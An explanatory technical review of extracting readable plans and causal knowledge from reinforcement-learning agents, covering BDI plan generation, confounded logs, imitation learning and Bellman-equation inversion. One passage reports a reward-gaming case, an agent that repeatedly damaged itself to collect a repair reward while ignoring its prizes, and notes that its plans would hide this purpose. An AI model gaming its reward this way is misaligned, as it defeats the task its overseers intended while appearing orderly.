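Feliu (2013), in *Use of Reinforcement Learning (RL) for Plan Generation in Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agent*, turned learned Q-values back into BDI plans. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid where a prize may appear in one of the corners and some cells can damage the agent. There are 25 positions, five possibilities for the prize (four corners or none) and two for the agent's condition (damaged or not), which makes 250 states. Collecting the prize earns 10, bumping into a wall costs 1, and suffering damage when already damaged costs 1,000. The agent first acted at random for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. For another 1,000 episodes, it took the best-known action 90% of the time. A program then wrote one AgentSpeak plan for each state. In ordinary language, the first plan reads:

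> **Trigger:** new belief, position (0, 0), prize in corner 0, damage status 0
> **Context condition:** the calculation of the return is done
> **Body:** move north; calculate the return

Feliu generated three such agents, for environments with different probabilities of damage, and ran each for 200 episodes. The approximate average returns were:

| Probability of damage | Q-learner, 10% random actions | Generated BDI agent |
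|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,750 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | −1,000 | 2,250 |
| 1 | −2,500 | 2,250 |

Feliu explains that the BDI agents did better because they never took random actions. The figures are therefore not evidence that the BDI format improved the policy. The learned plans were still useful, since a BDI agent with randomly chosen actions got stuck in a loop across a damaging cell, with a return of about −500,000.

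Anyone can read these 250 plans, but they retain hardly any causal claims. Each plan's trigger is a situation instead of a goal, its context condition is a bookkeeping flag, and its body contains a single move with no mention of what it achieves. When two moves had equal Q-values, the program picked one at random, and a reader cannot tell these random choices from vital decisions. The plans for each agent fill about 30 pages.

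Feliu gives an example of how easy it is to misread a learned policy. The agent travels from the repair station to a prize in a far corner, but if one traces its path by hand, it appears to shuttle forever between two cells. One of the cells on the way damages the agent, which changes the state and therefore the actions that apply from then on. The policy does not include the fact that this cell causes damage, so the reader also needs the transition function to predict what the agent will do.

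A policy's purpose can also be hidden. In one experiment, Feliu rewarded the agent for getting repaired. The agent learned to repeatedly step on a damaging cell and return to the repair station, ignoring the prizes. Plans generated from this policy would look as orderly as the others, since none of them would specify a goal.

### Storing a neural network's successes as plans

FALCON is a neural network that learns to associate sensor readings, actions and rewards. According to Feliu, its first test was a simulated minefield, where a vehicle with five sonar sensors had to reach a target without hitting a mine. TD-FALCON is a version that learns by reinforcement, and Tan, Ong and Tapanuj (2011) combined it with a BDI agent. As Bosello and Ricci describe the combined system, it works as follows:

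1. The agent has an explicit goal and looks for a plan that fits the situation.
2. If it has no such plan, it carries out the actions that the network suggests.
3. If these actions achieve the goal, the agent stores them as a new plan, together with the starting state and the goal state.
4. Whenever it uses the plan again, it adjusts the plan's confidence value according to the outcome.

A plan of this kind comes closer to a full causal claim than Feliu's, and in some ways closer than a hand-written one, because it includes the starting situation, the steps, the result and a measure of reliability. However, the first version of the plan rests on a single success, which may have been luck. It may also contain useless steps. If the robot turned around twice before pressing the button, the turns would become part of the plan. To find out which steps matter, the agent would have to leave them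 out one at a time and observe the result. Feliu reports that an earlier FALCON hybrid by Karim and colleagues (2006) relied on clues from a human expert when it extracted plans from the network. In both systems, whatever leads the network to suggest an action stays in its weights.

### Translating between intentions and policies

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, worked out how to translate between plans and policies in general. They assume that the BDI agent and the MDP agent share the same states, actions and transition function. They define an intention as a state the agent has committed to reaching, and an *i-plan* as a fixed sequence of actions for getting there. An i-plan *obeys* a policy if, in every state the agent expects to pass through, the plan's next action is the one the policy prescribes.

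Their algorithm turns a policy into an i-plan by following the policy from the current state, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome, until it reaches a state whose value is a local maximum. This state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the i-plan. For the robot at the closed door, the policy prescribes *press*. The most likely outcome, with probability 0.8, is that the door opens, and the policy then prescribes *go*. The resulting i-plan is "press, go", and the intention is to be in the next room.

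In the other direction, the algorithm gives each action in the i-plan a value that rises along the path:

value of the i-th action, in the state where the plan uses it = i × U

U is the utility of the whole plan, and all other state-action pairs get a value of 0. With U = 1, pressing at the closed door gets 1 and going through the open door gets 2. Taking the highest-valued action in each state gives a policy that follows the plan. For states off the path, the algorithm uses value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until all states have suitable values. If there are several i-plans, the algorithm processes them in order and continues the count from each plan to the next.

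Simari and Parsons also prove that if a BDI agent always chose the intention and the i-plan with the highest expected utility, its i-plans would obey an optimal policy, provided both agents broke ties in the same way. The BDI approach is therefore not inherently inferior. But always choosing the highest expected utility is a demanding condition, as they acknowledge, because a BDI agent normally commits to an intention before it has worked out how costly or how likely success will be.

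The translation loses the policy's response to a failed action. Under the policy, the robot presses again if the door stays closed. The i-plan has no step for this case, so the robot either walks into the closed door or has to stop and make a new plan. In the other direction, a policy made from i-plans captures the agent's intentions at only one moment, so it becomes outdated if the agent decides to recharge instead. Working out what the BDI agent would intend and do in every possible state would avoid this, but Simari and Parsons estimate that it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

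The mapping also does not carry over causal knowledge. The robot's original Q-value for pressing at the closed door, 0.878, depended on the button's success rate, but the new values of 1 and 2 reflect only the order of the steps. Value iteration fills in the remaining states by taking the effects of actions from the transition function, which both agents had from the start. A model-free learner would first have to learn a transition function to complete this step.

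Simari and Parsons suggest that the same translation could work for groups of states, such as all the positions within a room, but they had not yet tested this. Plans about rooms would be much closer to what programmers write than Feliu's 250 plans for single states are.

### Stating what a learner believes

A different approach leaves the policy as a table of numbers and makes the beliefs behind it explicit. Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, combine POMDPs with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. They distinguish two kinds of belief:

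- △φ means that the agent *explicitly* believes φ, because φ is in its belief base.
- □φ means that the agent *implicitly* believes φ, because φ is true in every state compatible with its belief base and with a set of background rules called the common ground.

For example, the robot may explicitly believe that the panel light is on. If the common ground contains the rule "if the panel light is on, the button has power", the robot implicitly believes that the button has power. A standard logic solver can check this. "Implicit" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the literature on learned policies. It covers what follows logically from readable statements, but not knowledge hidden in Q-values or network weights.

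In a *belief base POMDP*, the full state includes both the facts of the world and the agent's explicit beliefs. The agent observes only its belief base, and its policy assigns an action to each possible belief base. Engesser and colleagues tested this on the wumpus world, a game in which the agent has to cross a grid while avoiding hidden monsters called wumpuses, which make the cells next to them smell. Two wumpuses on a 7 × 7 grid can be arranged in 1,081 ways. The agent never forgets which cells smelled, so its belief base contains everything its past observations reveal about the wumpuses. This justifies using a form of Q-learning directly on belief bases.

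They compared a plain learner with three variants. One received a small bonus of 0.01 for each new smell, another had a *shield*, and the third had both. The shield is a rule that forbids a move unless the agent implicitly believes that the cell it would enter has no wumpus. Each variant had ten training runs of about 30,000 episodes, with regular tests on 100 separate starting positions. All four learned to reach the goal in most cases, and the shielded agents never ran into a wumpus. The agent with only the shield had the best overall result (the success rate minus the death rate), but it took longer routes. The bonus alone also helped, but less.

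Nearly all of the readable causal knowledge in this system comes from people. They wrote the rule that a wumpus makes neighbouring cells smell, and the shield for "up" relies on this action leading to the cell above. The logical language has no operator for actions and no probabilities, so an agent can express the belief "the button has power" but cannot directly express that pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.8. Anything it has learned about the results of its actions stays in the Q-values.

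### A plan and a row of Q-values

At the closed door, the robot's Q-values are 0.878 for *press* and 0.790 for *go*. We can compare this row with the hand-written plan by trying to answer the same questions from each.

| Question | Hand-written plan | Row of Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| What should the robot do at a closed door? | Press until it opens, then go | Press |
| What is the purpose? | To be in the next room | No answer |
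| How much worse is it to walk into the door? | No answer | 0.088 less expected return |
| How reliable is the button? | No answer | 80%, for someone who also knows the reward, the discount and how the door works |
| What does pressing the button do? | The order of the steps suggests an answer | No answer |

The plan is easier to correct piece by piece than the Q-values are. A programmer can replace the button with a floor pad without changing the trigger or the context condition. They can also add a plan for a new goal, such as recharging, without changing this one. The Q-values apply only to the reward they were learned for.

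Correcting a single Q-value can even make the robot behave worse. The worn-out button's success rate of 0.1 lowers the correct value of *press* to 0.474. If an engineer enters this number and changes nothing else, *go* stays at 0.790 and becomes the highest value in the row, so the robot walks into the closed door. The value of *go* should also have fallen, to 0.426, because it depends on what the robot can achieve from the closed door afterwards. Q-learning would eventually repair the mistake, but even with the largest possible step size (η = 1), the robot would walk into the door five times before it pressed the button again.

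The plan avoids this problem only because it contains no success rate. A programmer who learns that the button has worn out can rewrite the plan or restrict its context condition, but the plan doesn't help decide whether a detour is now better.

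## When does reinforcement learning capture causes rather than correlations?

The robot's Q-values at the closed door reflect what pressing the button causes, because the robot pressed the button itself and learned from the results. A second robot that learned from records of a person pressing the same button could use the same update rule and still end up with Q-values that reflect only a correlation.

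### Agents that choose their own actions

A conditional probability such as P(s′ | s, a) normally measures an association, so several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning needs causal models to predict the effects of actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, reply that an agent learning from its own actions already estimates causal effects. Their argument starts from the order of events. Rewards and next states come after the action, so they cannot have caused it. A misleading correlation between an action and a later result can then come only from a common cause that the learner does not observe. But an agent that chooses its own actions bases them on its observations, so it has access to everything that influenced its choice. This gives the equation

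P(Y | O = o, A = a) = P(Y | O = o, do(A = a)), if O includes every direct cause of A

where O is what the learner observes, A is the action and Y is any later outcome.

The proof follows from the definition of an intervention, which deletes the factor P(a | causes of A) from the joint distribution. If O fixes all the causes of A, this factor has the same value in every case that matches the observation and the action. It therefore cancels out of the conditional probability, so deleting it does not change that probability.

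The equation holds for rewards and next states, so it also holds for Q-values, which the Bellman equation defines in terms of them. A Q-learning agent can therefore learn the causal effects of its actions without a causal graph or a stored transition function, provided it tries each action often enough in each situation.

"Every direct cause" includes the agent's memory, so Schulte and Poupart condition on the agent's beliefs as well as its current observation. Suppose the button has a power lamp that the robot can see only from the corridor. The robot presses the button only if it remembers that the lamp was lit, but its Q-values take only the current camera image as input. Its memory then causes confounding, even though the robot learns from its own actions.

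The journal version, Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, turns the condition into a practical test: could the learner have carried out the policy that generated the data? It could if it observes everything that policy relied on. The test gives these results for common kinds of data:

| Source of the data | Are conditional probabilities causal? | Reason |
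|---|---|---|
| The learner's current policy | Yes | The policy uses only the learner's observations |
| The learner's earlier exploration, stored for reuse | Yes | The earlier policies used the same observations |
| Records of other agents, with nothing hidden | Yes | The learner sees everything that the other agents saw |
| Records of other agents, with hidden variables | Not in general | The other agents may have acted on something missing from the records |
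| Demonstrations by an expert with better sensors | Not in general | The learner could not have followed the expert's policy |

The Go program AlphaGo, for example, could learn safely from others' records. The first phase of its training used games between Go masters, and because both players see the whole board, the program had access to the same positions they did.

Surveys often make broader claims for causal methods. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, presents causal reasoning as a promising remedy for reinforcement learning's inefficient use of data, poor generalisation and lack of interpretability. This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's result, which is only that an agent learning from its own actions can estimate their effects without a causal model, as long as it stays in the environment where it learned.

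Even there, conditional probabilities cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Schulte and Poupart distinguish "What if I had taken the detour instead of pressing?" from "I pressed and the door stayed closed. What if I had taken the detour?" An agent learning from its own actions can answer the first from conditional probabilities. The second also uses the outcome, which is evidence about the environment's hidden state, and answering it requires a structural causal model. But an agent never knows the outcome when it has to decide, so it is unclear how useful such answers are for choosing actions. One proposal is to use them to generate additional training data.

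### A misleading log of the closed door

Suppose the button works only when the power is on. The power is on at 80% of time steps, independently of what happened before. A human operator sees a lamp that shows whether the power is on, presses the button only when the lamp is lit, and otherwise waits. A log records the state of the door and the operator's actions, but not the lamp.

Every press in the log opens the door, so P(open | press) = 1.0. A robot that cannot see the lamp will sometimes press while the power is off, and for this robot

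P(open | do(press)) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Both figures average over the two states of the power supply, but with different weights. The figure from the log depends on how often the power was on *when the operator pressed*, and it was on every time. The effect of an intervention depends on how often the power is on in general.

A learner trained on the log calculates Q(closed, press) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The correct value for a robot that can't see the lamp is still 0.878. If a detour worth 0.89 is also available, the learner wrongly chooses the button. A longer log would not help, because every additional press in it would succeed too.

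The mistake reduces expected return by only 0.012 here, but the learner cannot determine how serious it is. If the power were on at only 10% of time steps, every press in the log would still succeed and the learner would still estimate the value as 0.9, when the correct value would be 0.474.

An engineer who suspects a hidden cause can still use the log to bound how often the robot's press would work. With the door closed, the operator pressed at 80% of time steps, and the door opened each time. The robot's press would have worked at those steps too. At the other 20%, nobody pressed, so the result of a press is unknown. The true success rate is therefore between 0.8 and 1.0, and the value of pressing is between 0.878 and 0.9. The detour's value of 0.89 is inside this range, so the engineer cannot tell from the log which is better. The robot can find out by pressing the button itself. Pressing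 is better only if it works more than about 90% of the time, and a hundred attempts would usually be enough to tell 80% from 90%.

Adding the lamp to the log would solve only part of the problem. The engineer could then see that pressing works when the lamp is lit, but the log would still contain no presses with the lamp off. The equation for conditional and interventional probabilities can't be used to estimate the effect of an action in a situation where nobody took it.

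Schulte and Poupart's talk slides on the paper illustrate the same mistake with an invented story about an ice hockey coach. A rival team scores on 50% of its shots from close to the goal, so he tells his players to shoot whenever they get close, and they score only 25% of the time. He blames his players, but the rivals shoot only when they are healthy, and he cannot see who is healthy. Half of all players in the story are unhealthy, and unhealthy players never score. The mistake also affects longer plans. For a policy of shooting on half of all occasions close to the goal, the misleading probabilities give an expected return of 1/3 instead of the correct 1/6.

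Reinforcement learning in medicine often has to rely on existing records, which may leave out confounders. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives socioeconomic status as an example.

A robot that starts with Q-values from the log and then keeps learning from its own actions will often correct itself. It prefers the button at first, experiences failures, and lowers the value of pressing until the detour looks better. If the log instead made the button look worse than it is, a greedy robot would always take the detour and never discover its mistake. Bareinboim and colleagues treat learning first from logs and then from experiments as a separate problem, and describe a procedure for using confounded logs safely in one-step decisions.

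### Agents that do not know why they act

Schulte and Poupart justify their argument by saying that "an agent is transparent to itself". This is plausible for a program that picks its actions using recorded inputs and a random number generator, but less so for people, or for a machine whose behaviour depends on something it does not record.

Bareinboim and others began to study this case in 2015, using *bandits with unobserved confounders*. A bandit is a one-step decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Here, a hidden factor (the confounder) influences both which option the agent is inclined to choose and which option gives a reward.

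For an extreme example, suppose the door has two buttons, and electrical interference always disables one of them, each half the time. The interference also affects the robot's circuits and inclines it to press the disabled button. If the robot follows this inclination, it always fails. If it flips a coin, it learns the correct causal effect of each button, which is a 0.5 chance of success. But if it detects its inclination and presses the other button, it always succeeds.

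Randomising therefore gives the robot the correct average effect of each button, but not the best policy, because the robot's inclination contains information about the interference that is lost when it follows the coin. In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues develop this idea into *counterfactual policies*, which use what the agent was about to do, and describe how to learn them by randomising actions. Once the robot records its inclination, it can condition on it as an additional observation. If the interference affects its choices only through the inclination, Schulte and Poupart's condition holds again.

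### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An imitation learner copies an expert's actions, usually without seeing any rewards. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, it estimates the probability of each action given the observation, P(a | o). The learner has to work out which observations led the expert to act, rather than what the actions caused.

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues described how this can go wrong and called the problem *causal confusion*. Schulte and Poupart illustrate it with a car's own brake light, which comes on when the driver brakes. If the recording is so coarse that braking and the light fall into the same time step, the light predicts braking perfectly, so a learner could adopt the rule "brake when the brake light is on". When the learner then drives by itself, it does not brake, because its rule requires the light to be on and the light comes on only when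 it brakes.

In this example, the learner would have been better off without the extra information. Schulte and Poupart also describe a driving example from Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which the learner has too little. The demonstrators brake when they see the tail light of the car in front, but the drone recording them did not capture the tail lights, so the learner cannot see what the drivers responded to. Removing a car's own brake light from the data would help the learner, but removing the tail light in front would make its problem worse. Researchers therefore need to know what causes what before they can choose which variables to keep.

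Later work on causal imitation learning uses a causal diagram to make this choice. Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when behavioural cloning can match the expert's performance. They also extend it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the expert's behaviour, so that a learner with some knowledge of the reward function can do at least as well as the expert. But someone has to provide the diagram, so much of the causal knowledge still comes from people. In a different approach by Ortega and colleagues (2021), the learner needs access to an expert during training and cannot rely on recorded demonstrations alone.

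### Learning to experiment from other agents' experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether, despite these problems, an agent could at least learn from other agents' records how to find out what causes what.

Their main environment had five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph. The graph, the strength of each link and the amount of noise changed with every episode. The agent could set one variable to 4 or −4, and then saw the values of all five. It had five steps to explore, enough to intervene on each variable once. The agent was then assigned one variable and had to make its value as high as possible.

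An expert program produced the training data. It intervened on every variable in turn, used the results to infer the causal links, and then took the best action for the goal. The learner, a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, never acted during training and learned only to predict the expert's actions.

In the 1,277 graph structures possible in training, D never caused E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. At test, the agent had to maximise E in graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D. This was demanding because the network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so its design did not build in the assumption that a link from D to E would work like a link from A to E.

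The agent earned close to the highest possible reward on the new structures. Simpler strategies can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such strategies. One repeated whichever action had led to the highest value of the target variable, and another chose the variable that had changed the target most. The other two relied only on correlations. The agent matched the expert's optimal choices significantly more often than it matched any of these strategies.

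A second version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and a cue indicated which five. The agent learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone, even for combinations that had not occurred in training.

Two further tests showed what the agent's success depended on:

- **Experiments of its own.** When the agent could not intervene during the exploration phase, it did much worse, even on familiar kinds of graphs. Watching the variables change by themselves was better than nothing, but far less useful than intervening.
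- **Variety in training.** With 428 training structures instead of 1,277, the agent generalised less well. With 195, it generalised poorly and became worse as training continued.

The results are compatible with the confounded door log for two reasons. First, the expert based its choices on the goal and the results of its experiments, which the learner could also see. There was no hidden lamp, so the data pass Schulte and Poupart's test. Second, the learner acquired a procedure from the training data, but it discovered the new graph's link from D to E through its own interventions.

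Suppose the robot at the door has records of an engineer instead of the operator's log. The engineer visits hundreds of buildings, presses every button once in each, and then uses whichever one opens the door. The robot could learn this routine and apply it in a building where a different button works, whereas it could learn only to press the button from the operator's log.

Lampinen and colleagues also examined truly ambiguous data. In a game with coloured and textured shapes, every rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict written explanations about shape, such as "this object is uniquely square", later chose objects by shape, while those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied causal information that was missing from the rest of the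 data. The agents could not check them, however, so wrong explanations would presumably have led them to the wrong property just as reliably.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text, could carry out a text version of the experiments in this game. It was first given four worked examples in which the relevant property was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then identify the third property when that became relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues point out that text on the internet contains many descriptions of experiments and their results, which are records of interventions even though the model only reads them. Many later language models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they are no longer purely passive learners.

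The experiments used small graphs without feedback loops, and the agents' inputs and actions matched the graphs' variables exactly. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect agents trained on their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

### Demonstrations by several agents

Confounding is especially likely when several agents act at once. For instance, a shared plan can make one agent's actions look more effective than they are. Briglia warns in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies become brittle when agents cannot observe everything or do not learn from their own current behaviour, particularly in multi-agent settings.

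Suppose a door opens only if two robots press their buttons at the same time. At each step, the robots secretly agree either to press together or to wait together, with equal probability. In the log, the door opens every time robot 1 presses. But if an engineer made robot 1 press regardless of the plan, robot 2 would press only half the time, so P(open | do(robot 1 presses)) = 0.5.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives a formula for this situation. With s′ as the next state, a₁ as one agent's action, a₂ as the actions of all the others and H as the recorded history, it is

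P(s′ | do(a₁), H) = Σ P(s′ | a₁, a₂, H) × P(a₂ | H)

The formula sums over all possible actions of the other agents and weights these actions by how likely they are in general, rather than how likely they are when agent 1 acts as it did. It relies on the assumption that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their actions.

For the two robots, the formula requires the probability that the door opens when robot 1 presses and robot 2 waits, which never happens in the log. Ghosh solves this by adding randomness to the demonstrations. With probability σ, an agent ignores its plan and picks an action at random. With σ = 0.2 and two equally likely actions, each robot departs from the plan 10% of the time, and robot 1 presses while robot 2 waits in 9% of all steps. The new log therefore includes this case, and the door stays closed in it, so the formula gives 1 × 0.5 +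 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The formula is still necessary because the door opens after 82% of robot 1's presses in the new log.

Ghosh tested the approach in three simulated tasks: opening two doors in order, navigating to goals without collisions, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. An algorithm first inferred a causal graph from the demonstrations. A neural network then learned to predict the next state, using the graph to limit which variables could influence each prediction. For comparison, another network learned without a graph.

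More randomness led to more accurate graphs in all three tasks. It also improved predictions when the agents followed an adversarial policy very different from the demonstrations, reducing the error by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs tended to predict better (a rank correlation of 0.62), but this was because randomness had improved both. The correlation disappeared once Ghosh compared models trained with the same amount of randomness, and the network without a graph did just as well on the same data.

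Graphs did help when agents saw only part of the environment. In a stretched version of the two-door task with this restriction, the error with a graph was 0.53 times the error without one. Deliberately corrupted graphs made predictions worse in every group of tests.

These experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from removing confounding. Random actions also take the agents into more situations, so the training data cover more of what a new policy would encounter. Ghosh's tests with changed layouts suggest that this wider coverage matters a great deal. When Ghosh rearranged the space, the models' errors were typically 1.9 times those in the original layout after training with almost no randomness, and 5.3 times after training with almost fully random actions. The ratio may exaggerate the deterioration, because a model that is more accurate in the original layout has a smaller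 error to divide by, but random demonstrations clearly did not prepare the models for new layouts.

Random moves can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn about, since the agents in the corridor have to take turns. With real robots, such moves could be dangerous, and Ghosh advises against adding them uniformly outside simulations without a separate safety system.

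## What does a value function reveal about how the environment works?

Reinforcement learning normally uses the Bellman equation to find values. Someone who already knows an agent's Q-values, the reward and the discount factor can instead solve the equation for the transition probabilities.

### Recovering the button's success rate

At the closed door, let p be the unknown probability that pressing the button opens the door. The Bellman equation is then

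Q(closed, press) = 0.9 × [p × V(open) + (1 − p) × V(closed)]

The robot's table supplies everything except p. Q(closed, press) and V(closed) are both 0.878, and V(open) is 1. Rearranging gives

p = (0.878 / 0.9 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.8

This works because pressing has only two possible results, so one probability describes them completely. The greedy policy alone shows only that p is above zero. (An agent that pursues many different goals can reveal more through its behaviour.)

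### More outcomes than equations

Suppose that pressing the button can also jam the door for good. A jammed door has a value of 0, because the robot can never get through. If q is the probability that the door simply stays closed, the equation becomes

0.878 = 0.9 × [p × 1 + q × 0.878 + (1 − p − q) × 0]

This is one equation with two unknowns. One solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, which means the button never jams the door. Another is p = 0.976 and q = 0, which means the button opens the door 97.6% of the time and otherwise jams it. Any weighted average of the two also fits. The robot has the same Q-values and greedy policy in every case.

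A second value function can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose an inspection robot uses the same door but earns a reward of 1 when the door jams, which ends its episode. Its value for pressing the button is 0 if pressing never jams the door, and 0.024 if 2.4% of presses jam it. The two robots' equations and the fact that the three probabilities sum to one determine all three probabilities.

To state the general rule, let M(s′, g) be the score of landing in state s′ when the goal is g. It consists of any reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of being there. The Bellman equation becomes

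Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g)

The Q-values and scores are known, so each goal provides one linear equation for the unknown probabilities. With N possible next states, there are N unknowns and N equations are needed. One comes from the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, and N − 1 value functions can provide the rest, as long as no equation follows from the others. For example, doubling the reward for getting through the door would double every number in the old equation and add no information.

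*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves with a family of counterexamples that extra policies or discount factors are not a general substitute for extra goals. Suppose a button sends the robot to one of three rooms that it can never leave, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per time step. The expected return is the same whether the robot lands in each room with probability 1/3 or in the first and last rooms with probability 1/2 each, regardless of the discount factor and what the robot does in the rooms.

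### Wrong models that give the right values

The two versions of the jamming button are an example of *value equivalence*. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions over states, if applying the Bellman equation to any of those policies and functions gives the same result under both models.

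The set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions. If the reward is known, and there are S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of transition probabilities that can still vary freely is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

With three states and two actions, this limit falls to zero once there are two policies and three functions, leaving only the true model.

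Grimm and colleagues see value equivalence mainly as an advantage. An agent with limited memory does better to model what matters for its plans than to predict every detail of the next state. They argue that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise says that such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

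This freedom is a problem for anyone who wants to extract causal knowledge from an agent. A robot can plan with a model in which the button opens the door 97.6% of the time and otherwise jams it, and still get through the door as well as a robot with an accurate model. An engineer who checked the first robot's model to find out whether the button damages doors would get a false answer, even though the model is stored separately and the robot uses it at every step.

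### Identifying a single next state

Inversion is simplest when every action has exactly one result. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, makes this assumption and also takes the reward and discount as known. The Bellman equation then contains no average, so it gives the value of the next state directly:

V(s′) = [Q(s, a) − R(s, a)] / γ

The next state is the one with this value. At the door, Q(closed, go) is 0.790, and 0.790 / 0.9 = 0.878, which is the value of the closed door. Walking into the closed door therefore leaves it closed. This works even if the agent is not optimal, because the equation holds for the values of any policy.

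The method needs every state to have a different value. Adamczyk calls a value function *δ-separable* if any two states differ in value by more than δ. If each estimated Q-value is within ε of the truth, the method still finds the right next state as long as

ε < δ / (2/γ + 2)

The "2" allows for errors that bring the estimates for two states closer together, and "2/γ" allows for errors in the value calculated for the next state. The values of the closed-door and open-door states differ by 0.122, so the method could tolerate errors of up to about 0.029.

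Adamczyk tested this on an empty 5 × 5 grid with a random reward between −1 and 1 in every cell. With accurate values, the method identified the next state for every combination of cell and move. It worked despite larger errors in the values in tasks where the values were further apart, in line with the formula.

Random rewards make it unlikely that two states have the same value, but ordinary rewards often produce such ties. If the agent earns a reward only at a target in the middle of the grid, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the target, so the four cells next to the target have the same value. The Q-values then show whether a move brings the agent closer to the target, but not always which cell it leads to.

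In a continuous environment, Adamczyk requires the value to change by more than L for each unit of distance between two states. The error in the predicted next state is then below (1 + γ)ε / (γL). For example, a robot in a corridor might have a value function that changes by at least 0.1 per metre (L) and is accurate to 0.01 (ε). With a discount (γ) of 0.9, its predicted position is within about 21 centimetres of the true one. But in two or more dimensions, no continuous value function can meet this requirement, because it has the same value at many different points, just as many points on a map have the same altitude.

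Adamczyk suggests two ways to narrow down the candidates in such cases. If the agent cannot move far in one step, we can consider only states near the current one. We can also compare value functions for different policies, rewards or discounts, and keep only the states that fit all of them. Varying the rewards is safest, since two inescapable rooms that give the same reward have the same value under every policy and discount.

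The method can also mislead if actions have random results. For pressing the button, it calculates a next-state value of 0.878 / 0.9 = 0.976. No state has this value, but the open-door state has the closest one, so picking the nearest match would wrongly imply that the button always opens the door.

### How many goals are enough?

Letcher and colleagues extend the idea to random outcomes and to goal-conditioned agents, which have a separate set of Q-values for each goal. They prove that certain numbers of goals are enough to determine the transition function from exact Q-values if the policies, rewards and discount are also known.

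| Environment | Sufficient goals | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, one result per action | 1 | Almost any reward function |
| Finite, up to N results per action, candidates known | N − 1 | Almost any reward functions |
| Finite, up to N results per action, candidates unknown | 2N − 1 | Almost any reward functions |
| Finite, any state may follow | One per state | Almost any reward functions |
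| Continuous, one result per action | Goals covering the whole state space | Reward for coming within a fixed distance of the goal, which ends the episode |
| Continuous, random results | Goals covering the whole state space | Same kind of reward, and the same policy for every goal |

In the continuous cases, rewards that fall off gradually around each goal can reduce the requirement. For example, if every action has only one possible result, a large but finite number of such goals is enough.

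"Almost any" means that a reward function drawn at random would work with probability one. But people don't draw reward functions at random, and a single reward at the end of a maze often fails because of ties. Letcher and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the reward of every state removes the problem. If any state may follow any other, setting each state as a goal in turn, with a reward only for reaching it, works for all but a finite number of discount factors. In their three-state example, it fails only at a discount factor of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

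### P-learning

Solving the equations directly is practical only in small environments. Letcher and colleagues therefore introduce *P-learning*, which reverses the roles in Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them:

1. Start with a guess at the transition function, such as an untrained neural network.
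2. Pick a goal, a state and an action, and use the model to generate two possible next states.
3. For each next state s′, let the agent's policy pick an action a′ and calculate the mismatch r(s′, g) + γQ(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g).
4. Adjust the model to reduce the expected mismatch, and repeat from step 2.

The procedure uses two next states because the size of the adjustment depends on a product of two averages, and using the same sample for both would bias the result. Both samples come from the model, so P-learning needs no new experience from the environment.

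For small environments, the model can be a table of probabilities. If P is the column of probabilities for one state and action, Q the column of its Q-values for all goals, and M the table of scores, each step is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is the step size. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, this converges to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here P₀ is the initial guess, I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which generalises the ordinary inverse to tables that don't have one. The Q-values determine the first term. The second term is the part of the initial guess that the Q-values cannot correct, and it disappears if there are enough independent goals.

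With the jamming button and only one goal, the second term can produce invalid probabilities. If the initial guess gives each of the three results a probability of one third, the formula gives 0.53 for open, 0.51 for closed and 0.33 for jammed. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, but they add up to 1.37. Letcher and colleagues also describe a version that permits only valid probabilities, but it still does not identify which of the valid solutions is true.

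### Tests in a maze, on a robot arm and on a hill

Letcher and colleagues first tested inversion in FourRooms, a maze with 68 open cells and four possible moves. They trained agents with a form of deep Q-learning, extracted a model, and used it to plan for two goals that were not in training. Because the maze was small, they solved the equations directly instead of using P-learning's gradual adjustments.

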